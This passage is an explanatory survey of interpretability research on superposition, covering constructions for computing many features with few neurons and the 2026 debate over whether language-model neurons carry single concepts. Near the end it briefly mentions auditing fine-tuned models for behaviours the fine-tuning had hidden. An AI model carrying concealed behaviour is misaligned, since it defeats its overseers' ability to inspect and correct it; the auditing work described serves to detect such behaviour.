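An MLP block can compute more features than it has neurons only if features share neurons. Theoretical work shows that this is possible when few features are active at once, and puts an upper limit on how far the number of features can exceed the number of neurons. There is much less evidence that trained language models work this way.

### When sharing pays

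The toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 mostly store features instead of computing new ones, but they show when overlap is worth its cost. The data are artificial. Each of n features is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list of features, x, into a vector with fewer than n dimensions, and the transpose of W expands it again:

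x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared error of each feature, multiplied by a number that sets the feature's importance.

In one experiment, a network had to pass 20 features of decreasing importance through five dimensions. Without a ReLU, it always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when all features were usually active, but as the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

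The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why this works. If the features are assigned opposite directions, the network stores x1 − x2. When only the first feature is active, this number is positive and a ReLU recovers x1. When only the second is active, the number is negative and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers x2. Errors occur only when both features are active.

Suppose both features are equally important and each is active with probability q. If the network stores only the first feature and outputs the average value for the second, its expected squared error is q/3 − q²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, the error is q²/3, which is smaller whenever q is below 4/7. At q = 0.1, storing both gives an error of 0.003 instead of 0.031.

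The features' relative importance also matters, because interference from an unimportant feature damages the important one. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is still better at q = 0.1 but worse at q = 0.2. In trained toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement switched abruptly as sparsity or importance changed. Features also formed regular shapes, such as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions, though the researchers suspected that this regularity was partly an artifact of the toy model.

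### Absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues also reported that small networks can compute the absolute values of sparse features in superposition, a more substantial computation than storing features and recovering them later. If features don't share neurons, each absolute value takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Sharing neurons between features could reduce that number, as a small example shows. Suppose a block has 25 neurons and 50 features, and each feature feeds four neurons, two with weight 1 and two with weight −1. One can choose the groups so that no two features share more than one neuron. If only one feature is active, with the value −0.6, its two neurons with negative weights each output 0.6 and its other two output zero. Half the sum of the four activations is 0.6, the correct absolute value.

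Fourteen other features share one of the two active neurons, so each gets a false reading of 0.3, and the remaining 35 get zero. The block therefore computes 50 absolute values with 25 neurons instead of 100, though with some interference. A trained network need not use this arrangement, but any solution with so few neurons will also have some interference.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that trained networks may, in effect, be noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones. Computing absolute values is an easy test of this idea, though, because each output depends on only one input, while detecting a concept usually means combining several.

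### All pairwise ANDs

Hänni and colleagues studied a harder task, in which a single layer has to make the AND of every pair of m features available. For m = 10,000, there are about 50 million pairs. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair, with the activation ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Their construction needs far fewer neurons when only a few features are active at once:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, all with weight 1.
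2. Each neuron has a bias of −1. If c features in its subset are active, it outputs ReLU(c − 1), which is zero unless at least two are active.
3. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the activations of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

If A and B are both active, every neuron in this average outputs at least 1. If only A is active, a neuron outputs zero unless its subset contains another active feature. This happens in different neurons for different inputs, so the average stays low.

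Suppose that there are 40,000 neurons, that each reads any given feature with probability 0.025, and that five features are active. A typical neuron then reads 250 features, and a typical pair has 25 neurons in common. The average readings are:

| Which of A and B are active | Average reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.08 |
| One | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.006 |

When five features are active, ten of the pairwise ANDs are true. With a threshold of 0.5, fewer than one of the other 50 million readings would be wrong on a typical input. The block computes 50 million ANDs using 1/1,250 as many neurons as the obvious solution.

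This example gives every input feature its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition, a neuron's input weights become the sum of the directions of the features in its subset. With random feature directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, five active features would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.55 to the input of a neuron that sums 250 directions. The ReLU removes only the negative noise, so the average reading with only one of the two features active would rise from 0.10 to about 0.3. The ANDs would still be readable, but less reliably.

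The same method can compute ANDs of more than two features if the biases are lower. Sums and differences of ANDs give other logical functions. For example, the exclusive-or of A and B is A + B − 2(A AND B).

### ANDs that nobody trained

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. The readout for features A and B adds the activations of neurons in which their weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of neurons in which the signs differ. If at most one of the features is active, the two sums cancel on average. If both are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the difference is positive.

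This is a further reason for caution about linear probes. A probe could find "French and about cooking" in a model's activations even if training never produced a detector for that combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain an earlier finding that probes could recover the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models. They also warn that some features that sparse autoencoders find may play no part in a model's computation.

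### Hidden constants and logarithms

Theorems about this construction describe how the number of neurons grows as m becomes large, ignoring constant factors and powers of log m. The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives a rate of m^(2/3), which is about 464 for m = 10,000. Their theorem for a single layer with inputs in superposition gives √m, or 100. The exponent 2/3 also appears in their result for deep networks, which need extra layers to remove noise that would otherwise build up.

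Neither 464 nor 100 is a realistic number of neurons for this task. In the version of the proof for inputs with their own dimensions, a neuron reads each feature with probability log²m/√d, where m is the number of features and d is the number of neurons. For m = 10,000, using natural logarithms, this formula gives 3.9 at d = 464, which is not a valid probability, and it falls below 1 only above 7,200 neurons. To keep every error below ε, the proof uses a number of neurons proportional to log⁸m/ε². For 10,000 features, log⁸m alone is about 52 million, which exceeds the number of pairs, about 50 million. For a million features, it is about 1.3 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs.

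The proof uses such large factors because it has to cover the worst case. The 40,000-neuron example shows that a looser version can work at moderate sizes, but it depends heavily on having only five active features. With more of them, each neuron must read fewer features to keep coincidences rare, and then more neurons are needed for every pair to have enough in common. These are the sizes that keep the false reading at 0.10 and the overlap at 25 neurons:

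| Active features | Neurons for 50 million ANDs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 900,000 |
| 100 | 24.5 million |

With 100 active features, the construction needs about half as many neurons as the obvious solution. A better design might save more, but sparsity matters at least as much as the total number of features.

### How many features can a block compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied a slightly different task. A block has to compute a chosen list of F ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition, so that another block can use the results. They proved that the block needs at least on the order of F log F parameters and √(F log F) neurons.

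The proof counts the functions that the block might have to compute. F outputs have F! possible orders, and the order matters because later weights read each feature from a particular direction. Different orders require different parameters, so the parameters must be able to hold about log₂(F!) bits of information. For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to F log F. A square weight matrix for n neurons has n² parameters, which gives the bound on neurons.

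The bound on parameters doesn't depend on the activation function, so it applies to gated neurons too. It also holds for blocks that give wrong answers on a fixed share of inputs, if that share is below one half and the functions differ on enough inputs to be told apart despite the errors.

The limit is high for blocks in real models. A block with 16,384 ordinary neurons and a stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 134 million weights. At 16 bits each, these weights could specify at most about 86 million ANDs, or more than 5,000 per neuron. A trained block probably computes fewer, because training is unlikely to use every bit so efficiently.

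The result matters more for showing that a network can store far more features than it can compute. As calculated earlier, a space of 10,000 dimensions has room for about 70 billion directions that overlap by less than 0.1. But if we ignore constants, n neurons can compute only about n²/log n features, or about 11 million for 10,000 neurons. The number of features a network can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number it can compute grows slightly more slowly than the square of its width.

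Adler and Shavit also described a network that comes close to their lower bound, using on the order of √F log F neurons and F log²F parameters. For a million ANDs, again ignoring constants, this is about 13,800 neurons, compared with a lower bound of 3,700.

In the main part of the construction, each AND gets its own small random group of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs feed every neuron in the group, and each neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Two groups may share a few neurons, so a false activation can appear in part of a group, but a true AND activates all of it. The network averages over each group, writes the results in a compressed form and removes the remaining noise with a threshold.

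Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random group of neurons to each input, and compute an AND using the neurons that its two inputs' groups share. This method suits features that take part in many ANDs, while output channels suit those that take part in few, which Adler and Shavit think are more common in practice. Adler and Shavit's full network combines both methods.

Adler and Shavit's limit is roughly the square of the number of neurons divided by the logarithm of that number. For 40,000 neurons this is about 150 million, so the 50 million ANDs are within the limit, but for larger m the first construction exceeds it. It can do so because it keeps inputs and outputs out of superposition. Since it computes every pair, its weights don't have to specify which pairs matter. That information is in the 50 million readouts, which don't count towards the size of the block. A following layer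 with 40,000 neurons could use only a small part of the available ANDs.

### Reading codes from trained weights

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for output channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way. One network had 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the network learned to output "true" if at least one pair was active.

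The trained weight matrix looked random until Adler and colleagues placed the columns for paired inputs side by side and kept only the rows for neurons that raised the final output. In each of these rows, the two members of each pair had almost identical weights. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These six neurons form the code for the pair, and their biases were clearly negative, as an AND requires.

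Individual neurons were polysemantic. Neuron 4 belonged to the codes of four pairs, and it also responded to inputs 3 and 4 together, which were not a pair. But those two inputs shared only neurons 0 and 4, while a true pair such as 3 and 11 activated six neurons. Neurons that lowered the output, such as neuron 3, helped cancel the false signal. Neuron 3 responded to inputs 3 and 4 together, but inputs 3 and 11 had weights of opposite sign on it, so their effects largely cancelled.

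Adler and colleagues could recover the hidden formula without running the network. They took the absolute value of every input weight and matched each column with the column most correlated with it. When a network was trained on enough data to be accurate, this method almost always found all the pairs.

The network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, so the pairs didn't need to share neurons. Adler and colleagues suspect that training tends to find shared codes because there are many more of them than solutions with one neuron per pair. That would explain how training can produce polysemantic neurons even when the network has enough neurons to avoid them.

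A second experiment tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. The formulas had 32 inputs and up to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs, and the networks had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Training error appeared once the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to the network having no room for more codes.

This result is modest compared with the theory, in which the number of features can grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons. The test was demanding, since the false examples satisfied three of a clause's four conditions, and networks this small may be far from the sizes at which the theory's advantage appears. Even so, the networks did not show the predicted gain in capacity, although they learned the predicted codes.

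### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The theory assumes that each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. In the construction for pairwise ANDs, a single feature at strength 2 would make every neuron that reads it output at least 1. The block would then compute the AND of that feature with each of the other 9,999 as true. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that features with more than two values may be common in real networks.

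They also say it is unclear whether a large share of real features are sparse. A transformer must represent the language, grammar and topic of a text at the same time, and some of these features are active for long stretches. Adler and Shavit's construction works particularly badly with dense features. With v active features, the resources it needs grow by a factor of about v2^v log m. The v2^v term is 8 for two active features and about 21 million for 20.

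Even a toy network that appears to compute in superposition may be doing something else. One standard example of "compressed computation" has 50 ReLU neurons and seems to compute 100 separate ReLU functions. Its error is lower than that of a simple solution that computes 50 of the functions exactly and ignores the others. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) argues that the network exploits noise in its training targets that mixes the features together. With less noise, the network's advantage shrinks. The average error can therefore be misleading, and a convincing test would have to check that the network computes each function separately.

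### Predictions for single neurons

If a language model relied heavily on this kind of computation, few features would have a dedicated neuron. Hänni and colleagues expect such a model to spread most sparse features over more than a few neurons. The groups of early neurons that together identify "social security" only partly match this expectation, since three neurons were enough to separate the phrase almost perfectly.

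In the 40,000-neuron example, each neuron would respond to about 31,000 different pairs of features but be active on only 0.6% of inputs. Researchers examining one neuron at a time therefore couldn't conclude that a neuron has a single meaning just because it is rarely active.

The neuron's top-activating examples would also be unrepresentative. Its activation is ReLU(c − 1), where c is the number of active features in its subset, so the strongest examples would be those with three or more features active at once. These make up only about one in forty of the neuron's activations. Someone reading the top examples would see these rare coincidences and miss most of the pairs that the neuron helps to compute.

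Ablating the neuron would slightly weaken many features instead of removing one. Each AND depends on about 25 neurons, so its reading would fall by roughly 4%. Ablating all 25 would remove the AND, but it would also weaken many others that use some of the same neurons.

The theory doesn't predict that every neuron will be shared among features. In the toy models, common and important features tended to have their own dimensions, while rarer ones overlapped. By analogy, a language model might dedicate neurons to frequent properties, such as text being in French, and share neurons among rare combinations. If an audit found one main function for most neurons, that would be evidence against heavy sharing. But the audit could easily miss sharing among rare features, because each would account for few of a neuron's activations.

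## Whether one neuron stands for one concept

If a language model computed many features in superposition, researchers who examined its neurons one at a time should mostly find neurons that respond to mixtures of features. For over a decade they largely did, first in image networks and then in language models. In October and November 2026, researchers at the start-up Goodfire and at Anthropic published results that suggest otherwise. The two sides studied different models and used different standards for what counts as a single concept, so much of the dispute depends on what each number measures.

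### The older evidence for mixed neurons

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the explanation that was usual for years, which is that cats and cars share no underlying feature, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron just happened to respond to both.

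*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found single neurons in image networks no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, reflected less of what the network does and were harder to understand when they were based on neurons than when they were based on principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most.

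Two studies from 2023 extended this view to language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. One neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, which Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature from a sparse autoencoder scored 12. But one would most expect neurons to be overloaded in a model that has only 512 of them to cover all of its text.

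The other study, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, automated the work for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. The researchers then gave GPT-4 only the description, asked it to guess the activation at each token of a passage, and compared the guesses with the real values. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by what Cammarata calls the project's most generous measure.

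### A V shape in cats and cars

Cammarata started the OpenAI project and helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In an essay of 15 October 2026, he rejects conclusions he had helped establish. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

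The flames and pool tables are better evidence for the V shape explanation than the cats and cars. Any two pictures have something in common, so an explanation gains support when it correctly predicts the response to a third. That support is stronger if Cammarata settled on the V shape before seeing the other images. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a weaker claim than calling the neuron a pure shape detector.

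The same 2020 paper introduced superposition with a second example from InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and his co-authors interpreted this as a way to store the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and says he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they described.

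He also retrained InceptionV1, keeping the model size and training data the same but adding architectural changes that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after the changes. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. One neuron covered many kinds of car in small versions, while large versions had separate neurons for particular cars. He saw no sign that a shortage of neurons made the network combine unrelated things in one neuron.

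This is his most direct evidence against superposition among neurons, because the usual theory predicts more mixing when neurons are scarce. But Cammarata judged for himself which neurons were easy to interpret, and sorting images into a fixed set of categories probably takes far fewer concepts than predicting text does.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Cammarata explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something closely related, then something related to that. One neuron he describes detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small and makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

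Superposition and recursive generalization make opposite predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, a neuron can combine any features that rarely occur together, so a researcher who knows one of its triggers can infer almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, the triggers form a chain of related things, so each trigger a neuron gains during training should be closely related to one it already has. Cammarata says he has seen this everywhere he has looked, even in the neurons of the original InceptionV1 design that are hardest to interpret.

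Poor tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Mowshowitz quotes a case from a frontier language model in which a neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The decoded strings contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali revealed the same pattern, though Cammarata had thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture.

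Some published cases fit this account less easily. The Pythia neuron that responded to both "prime factors" and German words beginning with "Schönhe" has no obvious chain between its triggers, and neither do the neurons that identified "social security" only as a group. These neurons are in the early layers of small, fairly old models, while Cammarata's claim is strongest for large, recent ones, so both sets of findings could be right.

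### What 1.7%, 70% and 90% count

Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with gated neurons. He estimates that roughly 90% of its poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He also used modern AI tools to study 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study, and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times.

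| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | neurons whose automated description predicted more than half of the variance in their activation |
| 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | neurons in a sample of 500 with one main meaning |
| 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | poles with one main job, allowing for related offshoots |

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the definition in the first row and the count of 5,203 neurons. A description that captures half of the variance has a correlation of about 0.7 with the real activations. This is a high standard for a sentence or two of text, and a neuron can fall short of it even if it represents only one concept.

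Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 10 on the word "Titanic", plus random variation on every token with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a description of the neuron predicts the response to "Titanic" perfectly but none of the random variation. If "Titanic" makes up one token in 1,000, the response to it contributes about 0.1 to the variance and the random variation contributes 0.25, so the description explains only 29% of the variance. In passages selected so that one token in ten is "Titanic", the same description explains 97%.

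Both figures describe neurons in the same model, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects a change of definition as well as better tools. Nobody has shown how much is due to each. The 70% comes from a sample of 500, which gives it a margin of sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. That is small compared with the effect of changing the definition.

The 70% and 90% figures come from different models and count different units. If each pole of a neuron independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would meet that standard in only 81% of neurons. Many of these neurons would still have two meanings, one for each sign. Mowshowitz, who likes the essay, also points out that interpretability did not really jump from 1.7% to 90%.

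In a note to the figure, Cammarata says that the 90% changes with depth, with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what one regards as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because his tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that "boat" was about to come next. When he examined smaller sets of neurons closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He describes the overall score as a rough guide, which he included partly because early reviewers wanted one.

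The essay is informal and presented as a working hypothesis, and its language-model figures have not been peer reviewed. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since its business is interpretability. IBTimes UK reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026. These are reasons to give more weight to results that other people can reproduce, though they don't make the audit wrong.

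### From meanings to roles

In Goodfire's technical companion of 10 November 2026, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues ask what a neuron does inside the network. This largely avoids the question of whether two texts share a concept. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and call the result a subcircuit. They then group a neuron's subcircuits into clusters called modes.

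Under this definition, two very different passages belong to the same mode if they activate the neuron through similar connections and the model uses the neuron's output similarly. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

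Defining modes by connections makes the result depend less on what a person finds similar. Someone must still decide how alike two subcircuits must be to count as one, and the number of clusters depends on that choice. Weighting modes by their causal effect also favours common behaviour. A second mode that occurs once in a million tokens would contribute almost nothing to the total, even if it had a large effect when it occurred.

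The analysis concentrates on strong activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in every pass raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability. The damage is modest, but the weak activations are also where researchers would expect to find traces of further features.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

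- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model guessed the neuron's activation token by token from the description, in the range where activations are high. Putting these guesses in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could have repaired.
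- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the easiest to overrate. A description such as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would, so a high score doesn't show that a description is precise. Replacing the random text with passages about Wyoming would make the test harder. A 5% error rate also matters more for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge errs equally often on passages that activate it and passages that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also about 5,000 that don't.

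Simulation is a stronger test because it checks whether the description captures the activations the model relies on. If removing a neuron raised the loss on some passages by 0.010, and perfect guesses of this kind could undo 0.008 of that increase, guesses made from the descriptions would undo about 0.006. Synthesis shows that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, but neither test can rule out other causes.

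### What a neuron adds

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

The "John" neuron described earlier is polysemantic by the older standard, because its inputs concern both password-cracking software and the fourth Gospel, but by this standard it has a single function, promoting "John". Shone and Dunlap argue that earlier researchers looked too much at what makes a neuron fire and too little at what it contributes. One could reply that the two Johns are different concepts, so the neuron stands for one concept only if the word itself counts as a concept.

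Mixing concepts in the output vector has worse consequences than mixing them in the inputs, because the output vector is fixed. If v contained both "John" and "volcano", the neuron would promote volcanoes in every question about the Gospels, and later neurons would have to ignore or cancel the unwanted part. A neuron with mixed inputs but a single output concept doesn't cause this problem. Training therefore favors single-concept output vectors more strongly than single-concept inputs, and the 1% is weak evidence of how many neurons have mixed inputs.

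The figure also depends on what counts as unrelated, a term that here describes the concepts in a neuron's output, not the passages that activate it. A mixture of "John" and "volcano" should be easy to recognise, but the theory in the previous section describes more diffuse mixtures. In the example with 40,000 neurons, each neuron helped to compute about 31,000 pairs of features, so it would contribute a little of each pair to a later layer that used many of them. A lens would probably show such an output as an unreadable jumble. Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore good evidence against neurons with a few distinct, unrelated outputs, but weaker evidence against this kind of sharing.

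The work came out of a fellowship programme, and Anthropic published it on its own blog. It is still useful because a second organisation reached a broadly similar conclusion with a different method and different models, especially one that had done much to promote sparse autoencoders as a replacement for neurons.

### How loosely can "one meaning" be defined?

Interpretability researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay than many others were. Mowshowitz quotes two OpenAI employees who called it potentially historic, and an observer who said researchers in the field mostly found it "fine". IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considered it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic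 to him.

Cammarata recommends asking how one would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns, and one of his example neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Such a description may well be correct, but someone free to invent categories like this can find one for almost any set of passages. Recursive generalization allows even more freedom, because a chain of small steps can connect nearly anything.

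Cammarata answers that little depends on exactly where one draws the line between one concept and several, and that why things share a neuron matters more. He has a point. If a neuron's triggers are related, a researcher who knows its main job can guess where to look for the others, and a neuron with two or three neighbouring meanings is not much harder to use than one with a single meaning. It is therefore important to measure whether the triggers of one neuron really are more closely related than triggers picked from different neurons, because a plausible explanation of each neuron separately cannot show this.

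In such a comparison, called a null model, researchers apply the same procedure to something that should not have the property and see whether the result changes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows the need for one. Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, received automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. A random network still receives real words, so a unit in it can respond mainly to a few particular tokens by chance, and a description of those tokens will then predict its activations well. The paper recommends comparing results with randomised baselines routinely, and measuring how abstract the features are.

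This study concerned sparse autoencoders, but scores for neurons could have the same weakness. Comparing neurons with those in a randomly weighted model would test whether training made them interpretable, while comparing them with random directions in the same trained model would test whether they are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such advantage for the coordinates of BERT's sentence vector, though those are not MLP neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their study of modes, but their abstract gives detection and simulation scores without a matching score for random directions, so those two scores alone don't show that neurons are better units.

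The best peer-reviewed support for treating neurons as units comes from Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026), who found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. This supports Goodfire's view that researchers can study neurons directly, but it doesn't show how many neurons have a single meaning.

### Unusual text and complete explanations

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the text researchers use to study it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's results are based on, and suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The post is a forum comment with no experiments, but people want to understand models partly to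 predict their behaviour in untested situations, where a neuron's description is least certain.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that no one can guarantee a complete picture even if much of what a neuron does makes sense. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a harmful plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Reading every neuron correctly would not by itself reveal what their combinations do. The number of unexplained poles would also be large. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2–4% of its poles would be around 65,000 to 130,000.

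For some purposes, researchers don't need a complete account of what a model's neurons represent. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of open models before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training that can give a model new behaviour. The neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model. This evidence is useful because the test is whether the neurons' descriptions lead to the hidden behaviour, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines one concept. However, a few informative neurons can be enough to find a hidden behaviour but not to rule out every other one.

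### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many of the most active neurons it must keep at each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

In all four families of ordinary models, the required share of neurons fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed at each token still rose:

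| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test. A larger model starts with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise in loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 at a loss of 3, but 0.058 at a loss of 2.

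The study also casts doubt on how representative Goodfire's 7.8% is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, a router chooses a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but left intact another expert that the model uses for every token. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. The two percentages imply that the extra expert has about 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 selected. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, still a smaller share than any Gemma 3 model needed.

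In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly chemistry to one expert, even a neuron there with no particular preference will seem to respond to chemistry. In two of these models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting. The study didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

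Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether neurons have one meaning. A model could use 286,000 neurons at a token with each standing for exactly one thing, which would even fit Cammarata's view that larger models have narrower neurons. A neuron that is rarely active can still have many meanings. The counts show that as models grow, researchers may have to account for more neurons to explain a single token in full, however clear each neuron is. The study is a pseudonymous author's first post on the forum LessWrong and has had no outside review. A labelling study is planned to test the 90% directly.

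### Superposition in the residual stream

The dispute is about whether MLP neurons share the work of computing features, and it has little bearing on superposition in the residual stream. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes research that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore presented at NeurIPS 2025. They examined the vectors that represent tokens in the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models. The models represented all of their tokens, the vectors overlapped, and the overlap shrank in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The squared overlap of random directions shrinks at the same rate, which follows from the earlier estimate of 1/√d for the overlap itself.

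The residual stream would be crowded even if every neuron detected only one concept. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the MLP blocks write 192 output vectors for each of the stream's 1,600 dimensions.

Even a clean neuron can look polysemantic when the residual stream carries many overlapping features. Suppose a neuron's input weights exactly match the direction for "Titanic". Hundreds of other features will overlap slightly with that direction, and when several are active together, the neuron may respond weakly to text that has nothing to do with ships. These weak activations would make the neuron seem to represent several unrelated concepts, although it computes only one feature and the rest is interference. This could explain why descriptions work better for strong activations than for weak ones, and why the share of clean neurons depends so much on the threshold researchers choose.

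Whether one neuron stands for one concept also affects the choice of tools. If most neurons have an interpretable main function, researchers have less need to train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an MLP block. They still need a method for finding meaningful directions in the residual stream, because its coordinates have no special meaning.

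## How a later layer builds on an earlier one

Nothing connects a neuron in layer 5 directly to a neuron in layer 20. The early neuron adds hv, its activation times its output vector, to the residual stream, and the later neuron reads the stream with its input weights w. Its pre-activation therefore contains the term

h (w · v) / r

where r is the root mean square by which normalisation divides the stream. The number w · v acts as a connection weight between the two neurons. If it is 0.4, an early activation of 3 adds 0.6 to the later neuron's pre-activation when r is 2, but only 0.3 when r is 4. If it is negative, the early neuron inhibits the later one. A gated neuron has two connection weights from every earlier neuron, one for each of its readings.

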